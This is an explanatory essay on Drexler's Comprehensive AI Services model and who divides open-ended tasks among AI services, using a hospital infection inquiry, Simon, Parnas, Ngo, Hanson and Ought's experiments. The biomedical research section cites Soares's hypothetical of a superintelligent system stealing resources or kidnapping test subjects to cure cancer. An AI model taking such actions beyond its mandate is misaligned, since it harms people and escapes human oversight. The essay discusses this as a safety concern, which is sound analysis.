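# Who divides open-ended tasks in a system of AI services

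## AI services and how they are meant to share out a broad task

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which a growing collection of specialised systems has general ability, but no single system does. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He had been sharing parts of the text since December 2016, when researchers studying machine superintelligence usually pictured a single agent that plans and acts to reach its own goals. Drexler thought such an agent was possible and dangerous, but that it would add little to a world that already had good AI services.

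A collection of AI services can replace an agent only if something divides each new problem into parts that suit the available systems, assigns the parts, and combines the results into one answer. If only an agent with goals can do this, the model still needs an agent, but in a different role.

### Services, tasks and coordinators

Drexler uses "service" as software engineers do, to mean a task that one party performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. His standard example is translation. A translation system might use superhuman knowledge of chemistry or history to get a sentence right, but its task still ends when it outputs the translated text.

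When a task is too broad for one system, a coordinator has to split it into subtasks that different workers can do separately (decomposition), assign those subtasks, and combine the results into one answer or product (integration). A worker is a person or an AI system that does one assigned subtask. Integration also includes settling conflicts between the partial results and judging when the work is complete. The coordinator may be a person, a program or a group, and the term implies nothing about goals.

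Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services has that ability when it includes services that build further services. He calls this ability "a pool of functionality" and denies that it is a thing or an agent.

A single general agent also has to divide its work, but it does so internally. Drexler makes this point against the idea that one big system would be simpler. A black box that performs a complicated task reproduces the task's structure inside the box, where nobody can see it. CAIS exposes this structure, so that people can inspect the parts and the messages between them. This is a good argument about transparency, but it also implies that if the agent's hidden planner was doing necessary work, somebody must do the same work outside the box.

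### A hospital case

Suppose a hospital group finds that infections after surgery have risen for a year, and its board asks why and what to do about it. The group already has excellent AI services. One extracts facts from patient records, another identifies bacteria in laboratory samples, a third models airflow in buildings, and others handle staffing, purchasing and statistics. But nobody knows yet which departments or kinds of expertise matter. A resistant strain may be spreading, a supplier may have changed the disinfectant, or surgeons may be taking on older and sicker patients. It is also possible that infections have not risen at all, and that a new coding rule has caused minor wounds to be recorded as infections.

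This is an open-ended task, meaning that at the start nobody knows what its subtasks are or what would count as success. Early findings change what is worth doing next. If the coding rule explains everything, for example, the airflow study is a waste of money. The board also has not decided what it wants. Minimizing infections might mean closing two operating theatres and making cancer patients wait. By contrast, the group's annual infection report draws on nearly as many departments but has the same chapters every year, so any competent office can assign them.

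### Services that coordinate other services

Drexler treats coordination as another service. He argues from experience with software that combinations of specialised providers can deliver complex services, with some providers aggregating and coordinating the others. A service in the middle acts as a server to whoever called it and as a client of narrower services, and no service needs a view of the whole. A request for the annual infection report would set off calls to the records service and the statistics service, and the statistics service might in turn call a narrower service to handle missing data.

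Drexler finds the same pattern in human organisations, from Adam Smith's pin makers to the modern corporation. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend little on one another, so different people, or different networks, can learn and practise them in parallel. The manager of a chemical plant needs only part of what the chemists and accountants know. Drexler writes that cross-task management has "only limited overlap" with the core knowledge of the tasks it coordinates. If that is right, a coordinator could be a fairly modest system specialised in how the parts connect.

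The chemical plant is an easy example, however, because generations of engineers have already settled what a plant manager must ask a chemist. The hospital's coordinator has to judge whether the air in one operating theatre is relevant at all, and that takes some knowledge of microbiology.

Drexler points to a translation system, described by Shazeer and colleagues in 2017, that learned to divide labour without anyone designing the division. A managing component passes each fragment of a sentence to several small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks all begin with the same design and come to specialise in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning during training. This "mixture of experts" can raise a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. Drexler expects the incentive to delegate to grow as tasks become wider and less tightly coupled,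 meaning that work on one subtask depends less on what happens in another.

It is his best evidence that a division of labour can emerge by itself. But the managing component was trained on an enormous number of sentences with known translations, while the hospital group has one rise in infections and no known correct answer to train on.

Another question is who builds and places the coordinating service. Drexler answers a similar worry, about who develops the developers, by calling the regress "loopy, not infinite", since services that build services can also build and upgrade one another. That seems fine for construction, but it helps less with a live problem, because the board's question still has to enter the loop somewhere, and whatever receives it is the first to divide it.

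### Matching tasks to services by nearness

The 2019 report contains a more concrete proposal for matching tasks to services, based on embeddings. An embedding represents something as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of tens to thousands of dimensions. Deep-learning systems commonly use embeddings, and training places similar things close together. Drexler suggests embedding tasks and services in the same space, so that a task lands near the services that can perform it. Its position would reflect the nature of the work (vision, planning, language), the domain, the kind of output, and practical limits such as speed or model size. Each service covers a region of the space, broader services cover larger regions, and a region that no service covers corresponds to a service that nobody has built yet. Engineers can do the matching once, while they build a system,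 or software can do it afresh as each task comes in.

The usual measure of nearness between two vectors is cosine similarity. It is the sum of the products of their matching components, divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

A simple example in three dimensions shows how the method works. A records service is at (1,0,0), a microbiology service at (0,1,0) and a theatre-inspection service at (0,0,1). If the board's question draws equally on all three, it points in the direction (1,1,1). That vector has length √3, so its similarity to each service is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

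| Task | Records | Microbiology | Theatre inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's question, (1,1,1) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Count infections by ward and month, (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify the strains in stored samples, (0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Check air and cleaning in each theatre, (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No service fits the whole question well, but each subtask has a service that fits it perfectly, so the question should clearly be split. Nearest-neighbour search did not split it, because it only compares a given task with a stock of services. Somebody had already written the subtasks in the last three rows of the table before the search matched them to services.

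The search can produce a useful shortlist of relevant expertise. Drexler notes that two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions have a similarity near 0, so a score of 0.58 would stand out, and a request for the nearest few services would return these three. But the shortlist does not divide the task. The point (1,1,1) is the sum of the three subtasks in the table and also the sum of (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), so a task's position does not determine how to split it. Nor does it determine the order of work, because a sum is the same in any order, whereas the hospital would be wise to count first and inspect theatres later, if at all. And to place the question at (1,1,1), a system must already have worked out that records, microbiology and theatres matter, and matter equally, which is more or less what the board was asking.

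Once someone has stated a subtask, finding a service for it looks comparatively easy. Drexler cites an algorithm that returns 100 near neighbours from more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor. The Chinese retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products among billions of items and customers.

Tasks that no existing service covers go to services that build new ones. Metalearning systems, which can train a new model for a new task on demand, cover a broad range of tasks but need extra time, data and computing. AI research-and-development systems back them up, covering an even broader range but using more resources. They search through architectures, training algorithms and data sets for something that can do the task.

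A low score therefore has two possible remedies: the fallback of building a new service that covers the whole task, or splitting the task among existing services. The score doesn't indicate which is better. In the hospital example, applying the fallback mechanically would mean training a surgical-infection investigator because of a single unexplained rise. The fallback also involves splitting tasks, since Drexler expects high-level development services to work by delegating tasks and coordinating narrower services. He presents the task space fairly modestly, as a way of thinking that would remain useful even if engineers found better methods of matching.

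### The design loop

Drexler uses engineering design as an example in which the order of work is explicit. Suppose the hospital group has already decided that its theatres need new ventilation. A conversational interface takes in what surgeons and managers want, in ordinary language and with sketches if they like. A second level turns their wishes into a technical specification that covers air changes per hour, noise limits and budget. The core of the system then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates each one, and scores the results against the objectives and constraints. Useful designs go into a shared library for later projects. Those that survive screening and comparison with rivals may go into use, and experience with them informs the next round.

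Every step is a bounded job, and Drexler stresses that no component has the task of improving itself or steering the world towards a preferred state. He also expects finer division within the steps, because designing chips takes different methods from designing aircraft structures, and combining unlike subsystems is a speciality with its own methods.

The sequence comes from Drexler, who observes that human engineers organise design in the same general way. Engineering practice is a sensible source, and it explains why the loop suits ventilation, where engineers know what the system must do and can simulate it before they build it. But nobody can simulate why infections are rising until they have a causal account to put into the simulator. The scheme allows for flexibility between conversation and specification, where people and software refine the objectives and general approach over several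 rounds. An open-ended problem would have to become well specified at this stage. Drexler identifies the stage but does not describe how the refinement would work when the subject matter itself is in doubt.

### Biomedical research as many managed tasks

Medical research is a harder test of the model. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer and warned that the instruction would not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping human test subjects. Drexler replies that it is hard to see why developers would treat cancer research as one task for one system. Research already consists of many roles. Some people develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems, while others allocate money, manage projects, and compete with or review their colleagues. Physicians and health services treat patients with the results,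 and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the work. AI systems could gradually take over technical and managerial tasks, but human oversight would remain because law and ethics make it part of the task.

This is a strong reply to Soares, because kidnapping is not part of anyone's job and several parties could notice it. The reply is weaker on who divides the work, because it starts from a division that universities, funders and regulators worked out over generations. Two entries in Drexler's list, "project management" and "resource allocation", cover most of the coordinator's job. He says they require judging competing proposals by technical merit and by costs and benefits to human beings, but he does not discuss there how a system would notice that the proposal it needs is not among them.

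Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report describes separate services that help with separate problems in AI research, while human researchers still have to apply the insights and build something new. On this reading, automating every part might be possible in theory, but it would be nobody's first choice. Drexler expected more automation and wrote of it approaching completeness in research, though he allowed that defining and constructing tasks in AI research would depend on human insight "for some time to come".

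### Proposers, critics and people who choose

By 2023, large language models such as GPT-4 had challenged Drexler's 2019 account. These models learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then draft, plan and converse on almost any subject, so a single model could do many of the jobs Drexler had given to narrow ones. *The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) kept the division of work and recast it as a division of roles.

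He contrasts a unitary agent, which forms its goals, plans and actions inside one possibly opaque system, with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, people supply a goal as a prompt, perhaps with a budget and a sketch of the kind of plan they want. Several generative models propose different plans, and independent critics compare and evaluate them. Most of the plans are discarded. Various task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within schedules and budgets, and independent monitoring of the results leads to revisions.

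The hospital's board might enter its infection figures, a budget and a three-month limit. One model proposes auditing the coding of infections first. Another suggests comparing the genomes of bacteria from all the hospitals, and a third suggests inspecting every theatre at once. A critic objects that the third plan would use up the budget before anyone knew whether the rise was real. The board chooses the first plan, keeps the second in reserve, and will ask for new proposals when the audit is finished.

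Each proposed plan now contains one way of splitting the problem, so the board can compare several without having to invent any. This is an advantage over the search through task space, which needs its subtasks in advance. But the board depends on the models that propose the plans. If they all learned from the same literature and none of them proposes the disinfectant supplier, the board cannot choose a plan that includes it. Drexler asks for diverse plans and diverse critics, which surely helps but does not guarantee that the needed plan will be among the proposals.

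Drexler also warns against reading the scheme, which describes roles and relationships, as a set of small programs. One very capable model could in principle fill every role. He accepts a unitary agent for driving a car or playing a board game, but thinks that merging planning, decisions, management and auditing into one opaque process has serious drawbacks when building a factory or developing a drug. A commenter under the post objected that the details add little to the simpler idea of giving an organisation access to AI tools. The objection has some merit, and if it is right, the organisation coordinates the work much as it did before.

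*Role Architectures*, Drexler's March 2023 follow-up, gives software a larger part in dividing tasks. Drexler (2023) still holds that "choice is a human function", with AI systems evaluating and explaining the options, and he had argued in 2019 that people would keep strategic decisions for themselves. But models can help design the roles. A user can ask a model to decompose a task into roles, which Drexler likens to chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. "Planning a workflow is an aspect of the workflow itself," he writes, so a user can assign the planning like any other task. Even a long-term plan can come from a short job, so the planner can stop when the plan is ready.

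This is the clearest statement in Drexler's work of how decomposition might itself be a bounded service, but it covers only the making of a single plan. In an inquiry that runs for months, someone needs to remember why the first plan failed when it is time to make the second. Drexler prefers AI systems that treat each job as an independent trial, and where a task needs lasting memory, he wants that memory to be readable and open to audit. That would preserve the record, but he does not say who would read it and keep track of the board's question as plans change.

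### Orchestration becomes central

Two years later Drexler gave the coordinating role to the largest models. His essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published around June 2025 on his site AI Prospects, argues that economics favours using an orchestrator, a single central software coordinator that directs other AI systems. The computation needed to train a language model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more training text. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 of 5 billion. The small models cost less to run and together can hold far more information.

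According to Drexler, two other obstacles had held specialisation back. Making a good specialist model takes people who know the field, and few of them work in AI companies. Someone also has to choose which specialist to call, pass context between them, and manage the workflow. He argued that AI systems were becoming able to do this coordination themselves. Large models would become orchestrators, and "generality itself becomes a specialty". His example is Biomni, from a group at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

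The coordinator is now the broadest system in the collection, whereas in 2019 the mechanisms for sharing out work were narrow services and a search through vectors. But Drexler says in a note that an orchestrator needs "wisdom about what to ask or request" more than encyclopedic knowledge, and that developers could even restrict what it knows for safety. In the hospital case, though, knowing what to ask is the hard part. Drexler also cautions that a model specialising in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself.

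In 2026 Drexler looked back over twenty-seven articles in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, on the same site. He writes that "Orchestration has emerged as central" and takes the spread of systems with many components as support for his view that intelligence is a resource and need not come as an entity. The newsletter writer Jack Clark, in *Import AI 441* (2026), described this reframing as a move from singular systems to an ecology. Drexler's proposal follows the pattern of the open agency, now with institutions as the explicit model. Competing models generate plans, people with AI advisers choose among them, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with defined authority and resources, and assessment leads to revised means and sometimes revised ends. Drexler observes that human institutions already work like this, since a spacecraft can reach the Moon even though nobody understands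 the whole mission and no unified agent controls it. Such projects do, however, employ many people solely to make the parts fit together.

The essay continues, "Execution decomposes into bounded tasks", without specifying who divides the work. This hardly matters for familiar work, since engineers or administrators have fixed the division in advance and software can follow it. For a new problem, someone or something has to make the division. From 2023 onwards, Drexler's scheme assigns this job to a generative model, which proposes plans for people to accept or reject. The scheme gives the model a budget and competitors, but no method for finding a good division and no rule for telling whether a task needs to be divided or needs a new service.

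The middle of a job is open-ended too. Suppose the hospital's audit shows that coding accounts for half the rise. Someone must then recognize that the other half is real, cancel the subtasks that no longer make sense, redirect the laboratory and decide whether the board's original question still stands. Drexler places this work under monitoring and revision in the open agency, but says little more about it.

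Drexler leaves out part of this detail deliberately. As he explained in 2019, the services model starts with a desired behaviour and leaves until later the question of how engineers might implement it. That is ordinary good practice in software, and it lets him describe a coordinating service without saying how it works internally. But whether such a service can handle the hospital's question without pursuing its own goals depends on how it works internally.

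## Which tasks can be split, and what splitting costs

The difficulty of a coordinator's job depends partly on how much the parts of the task affect one another. When the parts are nearly independent, the coordinator can hand them out and wait for the results. But if they constantly affect one another, the workers will need so much from each other that a single worker might do better alone. Most work is somewhere in between, and the hospital's question presumably is too.

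### Near decomposability

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so their totals and averages matter but most details don't.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. At first, the temperature varies a lot between cubicles. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is almost uniform. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's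 temperature.

Simon puts this into a matrix, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The entry is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition, and small if a room wall separates them. When the table lists the cubicles room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. The smaller ε is, the closer the rooms are to being independent of one another.

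The same matrix can describe a division of labour if its entries stand for questions and answers exchanged between people instead of heat exchanged between cubicles. The hospital's laboratory staff can spend a week growing bacteria and comparing notes among themselves, and at the end of it the records office needs to know only which strains turned up in which months. A coordinator who reads one summary from each group would miss little. Drexler's claim that managing a complex task overlaps only slightly with the specialists' knowledge is plausible when most exchanges stay within groups like this. If people exchanged as much across groups as within them, a coordinator would have to follow each person's work.

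Simon acknowledges that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems meet the condition, but argues that it is common in the world we live in. For example, the bonds inside a molecule are much stronger than the forces between molecules, and most people in an organisation deal with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates. He mentions an awkward case from economics, where most industries trade heavily with a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. Staffing in a hospital may be similar, since a shortage of nurses affects cleaning, record-keeping and the choice of patients at once.

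Simon himself also raises a problem with the evidence. Complex systems without this structure might largely escape our observation and understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He leaves open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that aren't. The same doubt applies to work. Institutions have had generations to take on the problems that split well, so their record is weaker evidence about the problems that remain.

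Even a good division loses something. Simon observes that an outline can show how its main headings relate to each other and how the items under each heading relate, but not how a detail under one heading relates to a detail under another. Suppose a cleaner moved from one operating theatre to another in the month when a particular strain appeared there. The move might appear in the staffing report and the strain in the laboratory report, but both would be left out of the summaries, because neither fact is important within its own department.

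### What a split gains

Simon illustrates the benefit with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of them into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted while adding a part, Simon roughly estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000 times.

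An inquiry that lasts for months is interrupted many times. Staff leave, budgets run out, and an AI service built to Drexler's preferred design starts each job with only the written record. A finished audit of the hospital's coding rule would survive these interruptions, but a half-formed theory about what might be going on would probably be lost.

Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Having separate dials makes the job easier only when a click shows that one of them is right.

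Dividing a task helps most when workers can tell that their own part is right without waiting for the whole. The coding audit can be checked this way, because the auditors can apply the old and new rules to the same patient notes and count the extra infections recorded under the new rule. A proposal to replace the ventilation can't, because only the following year's infection figures would show whether it was right, and by then much else would have changed. Simon argues that people narrow a search either by such signs of progress or by drawing on similar problems they have solved before, and with a new problem they have fewer similar ones to draw on.

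### Six pieces of work

A small calculation shows what a bad split costs. Suppose the hospital's inquiry comes down to six pieces of work:

- A, the audit of the coding rule
- B, the count of infections by theatre and month
- C, the adjustment for older and sicker patients
- D, the identification of bacterial strains
- E, the inspection of the theatres
- F, the check on the disinfectant

The tasks in eight pairs depend on each other. The audit, the count and the adjustment all use the same patient records (AB, AC and BC). The strains, the theatres and the disinfectant are linked because inspectors want to know which strains to look for and whether the disinfectant kills them (DE, DF and EF). The other two dependencies run between these groups. Laboratory results can confirm whether a coded infection was real (AD), and inspectors can use the count to decide which theatres to visit first (BE).

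Suppose two teams take three pieces each. If one team takes ABC and the other DEF, the only dependencies between the teams are AD and BE. If they take ABF and CDE, there are six dependencies between the teams, and only AB and DE stay within a team. Suppose also that, for each dependency between the teams, one team gets what it needs from the other with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The probability that both teams get everything they need from each other is 0.9² = 0.81 for the first split and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 for the second.

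| Division | Dependencies cut | Everything gets across (0.9 each) | Everything gets across (0.99 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker does all six | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ABC and DEF | 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| ABF and CDE | 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Six separate workers | 8 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

A single worker always does best on this measure, so dividing a task must be justified by gains in speed, expertise or independent checking. The last column shows that better communication can largely make up for a poor split. At 0.99, the gap between the two divisions into teams shrinks from 28 percentage points to about 4.

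But the coordinator can choose ABC and DEF only if they know the dependencies. There are ten ways to divide six items into two teams of three, and a coordinator who picked one at random would face an average probability of about 0.61. Partial knowledge may not help much. Suppose the coordinator knows at the start only that the count depends on the audit (AB) and that the inspection depends on the strains (DE). Only two of the ten divisions keep both pairs together. ABC/DEF is the best of the ten and ABF/CDE is one of the three worst, but the coordinator doesn't yet know enough to choose between them.

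In a new problem, people discover the other dependencies by doing the work. The link between strains and disinfectant (DF) may be discovered only when a laboratory technician notices that one strain survives the product. By then the disinfectant may be with the wrong team. Somebody has to notice that the division no longer fits. The coordinator can then move the disinfectant, which adds a hand-over that the original plan did not include, or leave it where it is and set up a new channel between the teams.

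The example is easier than real work because it treats all eight dependencies as equally important. If the strain's resistance explains the whole rise, losing DF ruins the inquiry even if workers pass on the other seven. The example also covers only information passed between workers, and leaves out mistakes someone can make when combining correct results.

### Hiding the decisions that may change

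Programmers faced the same problem early, because large programs need many people. The textbook advice in 1972 was to divide a program into well-defined modules, usually with no guidance on how to choose them. David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing one small program. He used "module" to mean a responsibility that could be assigned to a person or group, so his argument applies to more than software.

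The program produces an index of lines of text. It moves the first word of each line to the end and repeats this until every word has been first. Then it lists all the resulting lines in alphabetical order, so that a reader can find a title by any word in it. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as if it were a large project.

His first division follows the steps of the work. One module reads the lines and stores them in memory, the next computes the shifted versions, a third sorts them and a fourth prints them, while a small master module runs the four in order. Parnas reports that most programmers in small experiments proposed roughly this division. In the second division, only one module depends on where and how the program stores lines. Every other module that needs a character calls the storage module with a line, word and position. Other modules likewise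 call the shifting and sorting modules without depending on how they work.

Both divisions work, and the finished programs might be identical. The divisions differ in which modules a programmer would have to rewrite if a design decision changed. Parnas lists five decisions that might well change and traces the modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Division by steps | Division by hidden decisions |
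|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input module | Input module |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each memory word | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
| Sorting everything once, in advance | Sorting and output | Sorting |

Parnas concludes that it is almost always wrong to begin with a flowchart of the steps. He proposes that designers instead list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one to a module that hides it from the rest. Groups can then start separate work sooner, because they need to agree on little more than the names of some functions and their inputs, whereas dividing by flowchart requires them to jointly design the tables that pass between modules. Parnas also thinks this division is easier to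 understand one module at a time, though he calls that judgement subjective.

The hospital could make the same mistake by appointing one team to gather data, another to analyse it and a third to write recommendations. If the definition of a surgical infection then changed, all three would have to revise their work. On Parnas's principle, only one worker would apply the definition, and the others would send that worker each case to find out whether it counted as a surgical infection. A new coding rule would then change some of the answers, but the other workers could keep their methods.

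This eases the difficulty in the six-item example, since a coordinator can often guess which assumptions are doubtful before anyone knows all the dependencies. The hospital group, for example, had good reason to doubt its infection figures from the first day. But a decision can still affect other workers even when they can't see how it was made. If a stricter definition of infection removes nearly all the extra cases, the theatre inspectors no longer have a reason to inspect, however well the coordinator divided the work.

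In Parnas's second division, modules call one another constantly, so a straightforward version would run more slowly. He proposed special tools to combine the modules in the finished code. When people divide work this way, they lose time asking questions and waiting for answers. Parnas also admits to a design error. His definition of the shifting module specified the order of the shifted lines, which was unnecessary and ruled out a version that would have produced them in alphabetical order from the start. He saw the error only in hindsight, even though the program was small and he knew exactly what it was for.

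### Work that resists splitting

A task can be split well only if it has a natural boundary. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that many complex tasks have one. He expects AI services to replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he objects to the idea that services could go on to match such a system, because he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent.

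His example is the post he was writing. For most of the time he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that understood it would work with another that wrote the essay.

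Understanding and writing are closely linked, like two cubicles in one room in Simon's example. Each sentence tests the writer's impression of the material and may change it, so each activity affects the other from minute to minute, and a daily summary would arrive too late. This seems true of much intellectual work. A microbiologist who reads the hospital's files may form a hunch in the same way, and could not list what went into it.

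But checking and criticism of Ngo's post were split from the writing, even though understanding was not. Drexler read early drafts and corrected the summary of his views, and three other researchers gave feedback. None of them needed Ngo's whole impression to spot a mistake. This is roughly the division between proposers and critics that Drexler adopted in 2023.

Ngo also objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module in a system does and what passes through the interfaces between modules. He accepts that a very capable system may contain modules, but he expects systems built under this requirement to lose to systems that learn their own internal divisions, because people don't know what the best divisions look like. In 2019, end-to-end training, in which a single learning process adjusts a whole system from raw input to final output, was already beating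 hand-divided designs on relatively simple tasks.

If Ngo is right, the transparency that Drexler wanted from services would reduce performance. Ngo adds that without some requirement of this kind, calling something a "service" offers little reassurance, because each lobe of the human brain could count as one.

The evidence from end-to-end training applies less well to open-ended tasks, for the same reason that Drexler's translation example does. The hospital has no stock of solved cases to learn from, so any way a system divided the work there would have to come from training on other problems. It might transfer well, but success on tasks with plentiful examples doesn't show that it would.

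### Specialisation and the crux

In his 2019 report, Drexler asks what it would mean to train one system end to end for conversation, driving and AI research. Someone would have to choose inputs, outputs and a measure of success that taught all three well. He expects better results from components that learn one thing thoroughly and serve many purposes. For example, a driving system trained only on roads will seldom see a child chase a ball, but a general model of human behaviour could learn about it from playgrounds. Likewise, a system for theoretical physics would do better with access to one that is strong in mathematics.

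Ngo draws the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. He says people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need the same faculties, merging those services into one entity will probably be more efficient. But services can also share a component without merging, just as two departments can use the same statistician. The choice between sharing and merging depends again on coupling.

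Drexler draws his broader argument from organisations, where specialists learn and practise loosely connected subjects in parallel. He adds that merging the daily work of organic chemists with that of accountants would bring little benefit, even without human limits on memory and communication.

The part of this argument about learning has weakened since 2019, because large language models learn chemistry and accounting in a single training process and can answer ordinary questions in either. The part about doing the work has held up better. A firm that uses one model for both subjects still has little reason to combine a query about a reaction with a query about an invoice. But those are familiar tasks, and someone investigating a new problem may need the chemistry and the invoices together, for example to notice that a cheaper disinfectant arrived in the same month as the first resistant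 strain.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report and discussed it with both men, agreed that the central question was whether tasks can be decomposed. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2019), quotes Shah's forecast that collections of services would arrive first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing. Once developers could build a single integrated agent, Shah expected it to do better at most tasks. He suspected that people divide large tasks mainly because their brains and experience are limited. Drexler, by contrast, thought that the tasks themselves involved few connections between distant subjects.

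Shah also conceded that a structured system would cope better with conditions unlike those of its training, and he compared the two designs only by performance on a given task. An advantage under unfamiliar conditions could matter a lot on an open-ended task. But Shah also noted that researchers who move between fields sometimes make contributions that more experienced specialists miss. That favours keeping a good deal of knowledge in one place.

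Drexler thinks people can oversee a system of opaque components if they can see how it fits together, so he does not require that they be able to read everything that passes between components. He allows that distinct components may be deeply integrated, even in how they represent information. This narrows his disagreement with Ngo, but it gives up some of the openness that made services attractive. For example, a hospital board might know that the records service sent the laboratory service a message but be unable to read it.

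### How lumpy tasks are

Hanson describes the dispute as one about "lumps", wide sets of tasks that one service performs and that would become much less efficient if split up. He had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that a single small system is unlikely to suddenly leap past all others. He reads Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks, and Drexler's critics as predicting large natural lumps. He notes that everyone involved agrees it is easier to see and control what passes between services than what happens inside them.

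Hanson takes his evidence from economists, who have studied firm size at length, often as a choice between making something and buying it. A firm does better to make what it has to coordinate tightly with its central decisions, or what it would struggle to describe in a contract. Where neither reason applies, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Because of this, Hanson says, most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to merge each industry into a monopoly and the monopolies into a few giants, and many people found this plausible.

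The make-or-buy test is also useful to a coordinator. The hospital could send its stored samples to an outside laboratory, because "identify the strains in these 200 tubes" can be written into a contract. "Find out whether anything about our theatres matters" is too open-ended for that, and whoever takes it on will have to keep asking what the board wants.

The comparison is limited because a firm that makes something in-house still divides the work among departments, which managers coordinate. A firm's size therefore shows where contracts stop working, which may be well before the work becomes impossible to divide. A large AI lump could likewise contain many parts. This would help Drexler's argument if people could see the parts, but it would not reassure anyone worried about what the lump as a whole might do.

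Hanson accuses the critics of ignoring the history of software and business because they imagine AI as something new and undivided. He says newcomers to both fields routinely overestimate how easy it is to build huge firms and large unstructured programs. He grants that machine-learning systems show less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but considers it a "vast exaggeration" to infer that much larger systems will have little internal structure. This is a fair warning against extrapolating from a few successes of end-to-end training, but it is less effective against Ngo, who expects plenty of internal structure and doubts only that people will be able to specify or follow it.

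Peter McCluskey, another reviewer whom Hanson quotes, thinks splitting a task can delay the result. If people break the search for a cancer cure into narrower goals and check that each is compatible with human welfare, he expects the cure to arrive later than a unified agent would deliver it, perhaps by hours or months. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would push people strongly towards using such an agent, but he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling. A delay of hours would matter little to the hospital, but if the checks took months, patients might catch infections that a quicker inquiry would have prevented.

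### Working from a fragment

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people or AI systems can do difficult intellectual work in small pieces, even when each worker sees very little of the rest. This is about the strongest claim that can be made for splitting tasks. If it is true of most problems, bounded services could do very broad jobs well, and Ngo's essay would be either an exception or a task that nobody had yet found a good way to divide.

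Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried this with people around 2019. In its relay programming experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns working on mathematical puzzles. Each one read earlier participants' code and notes, added what they could, and left the result for the next. In another experiment, participants judged short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Ought reported that this method could catch some bad arguments when participants found a step implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of a few steps.

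Disagreement over single steps is so damaging because errors accumulate over an argument. If each participant judges a step correctly nine times out of ten, the chance of judging all five steps of an argument correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A majority vote among three participants raises the chance to 0.972 for each step and about 0.87 for all five. This assumes that the participants err independently. If a step is misleading only to someone who has not read the review, all three are likely to make the same mistake, and adding a fourth or fifth won't help.

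Both experiments gave the workers more help than an open-ended task would. The puzzles had fixed wording and answers that anyone could check, so the relay always had something like Simon's click at the end. Participants in the second experiment received arguments already divided into steps, so it tested whether workers can manage with little context once somebody has split the task, but did not test the splitting itself.

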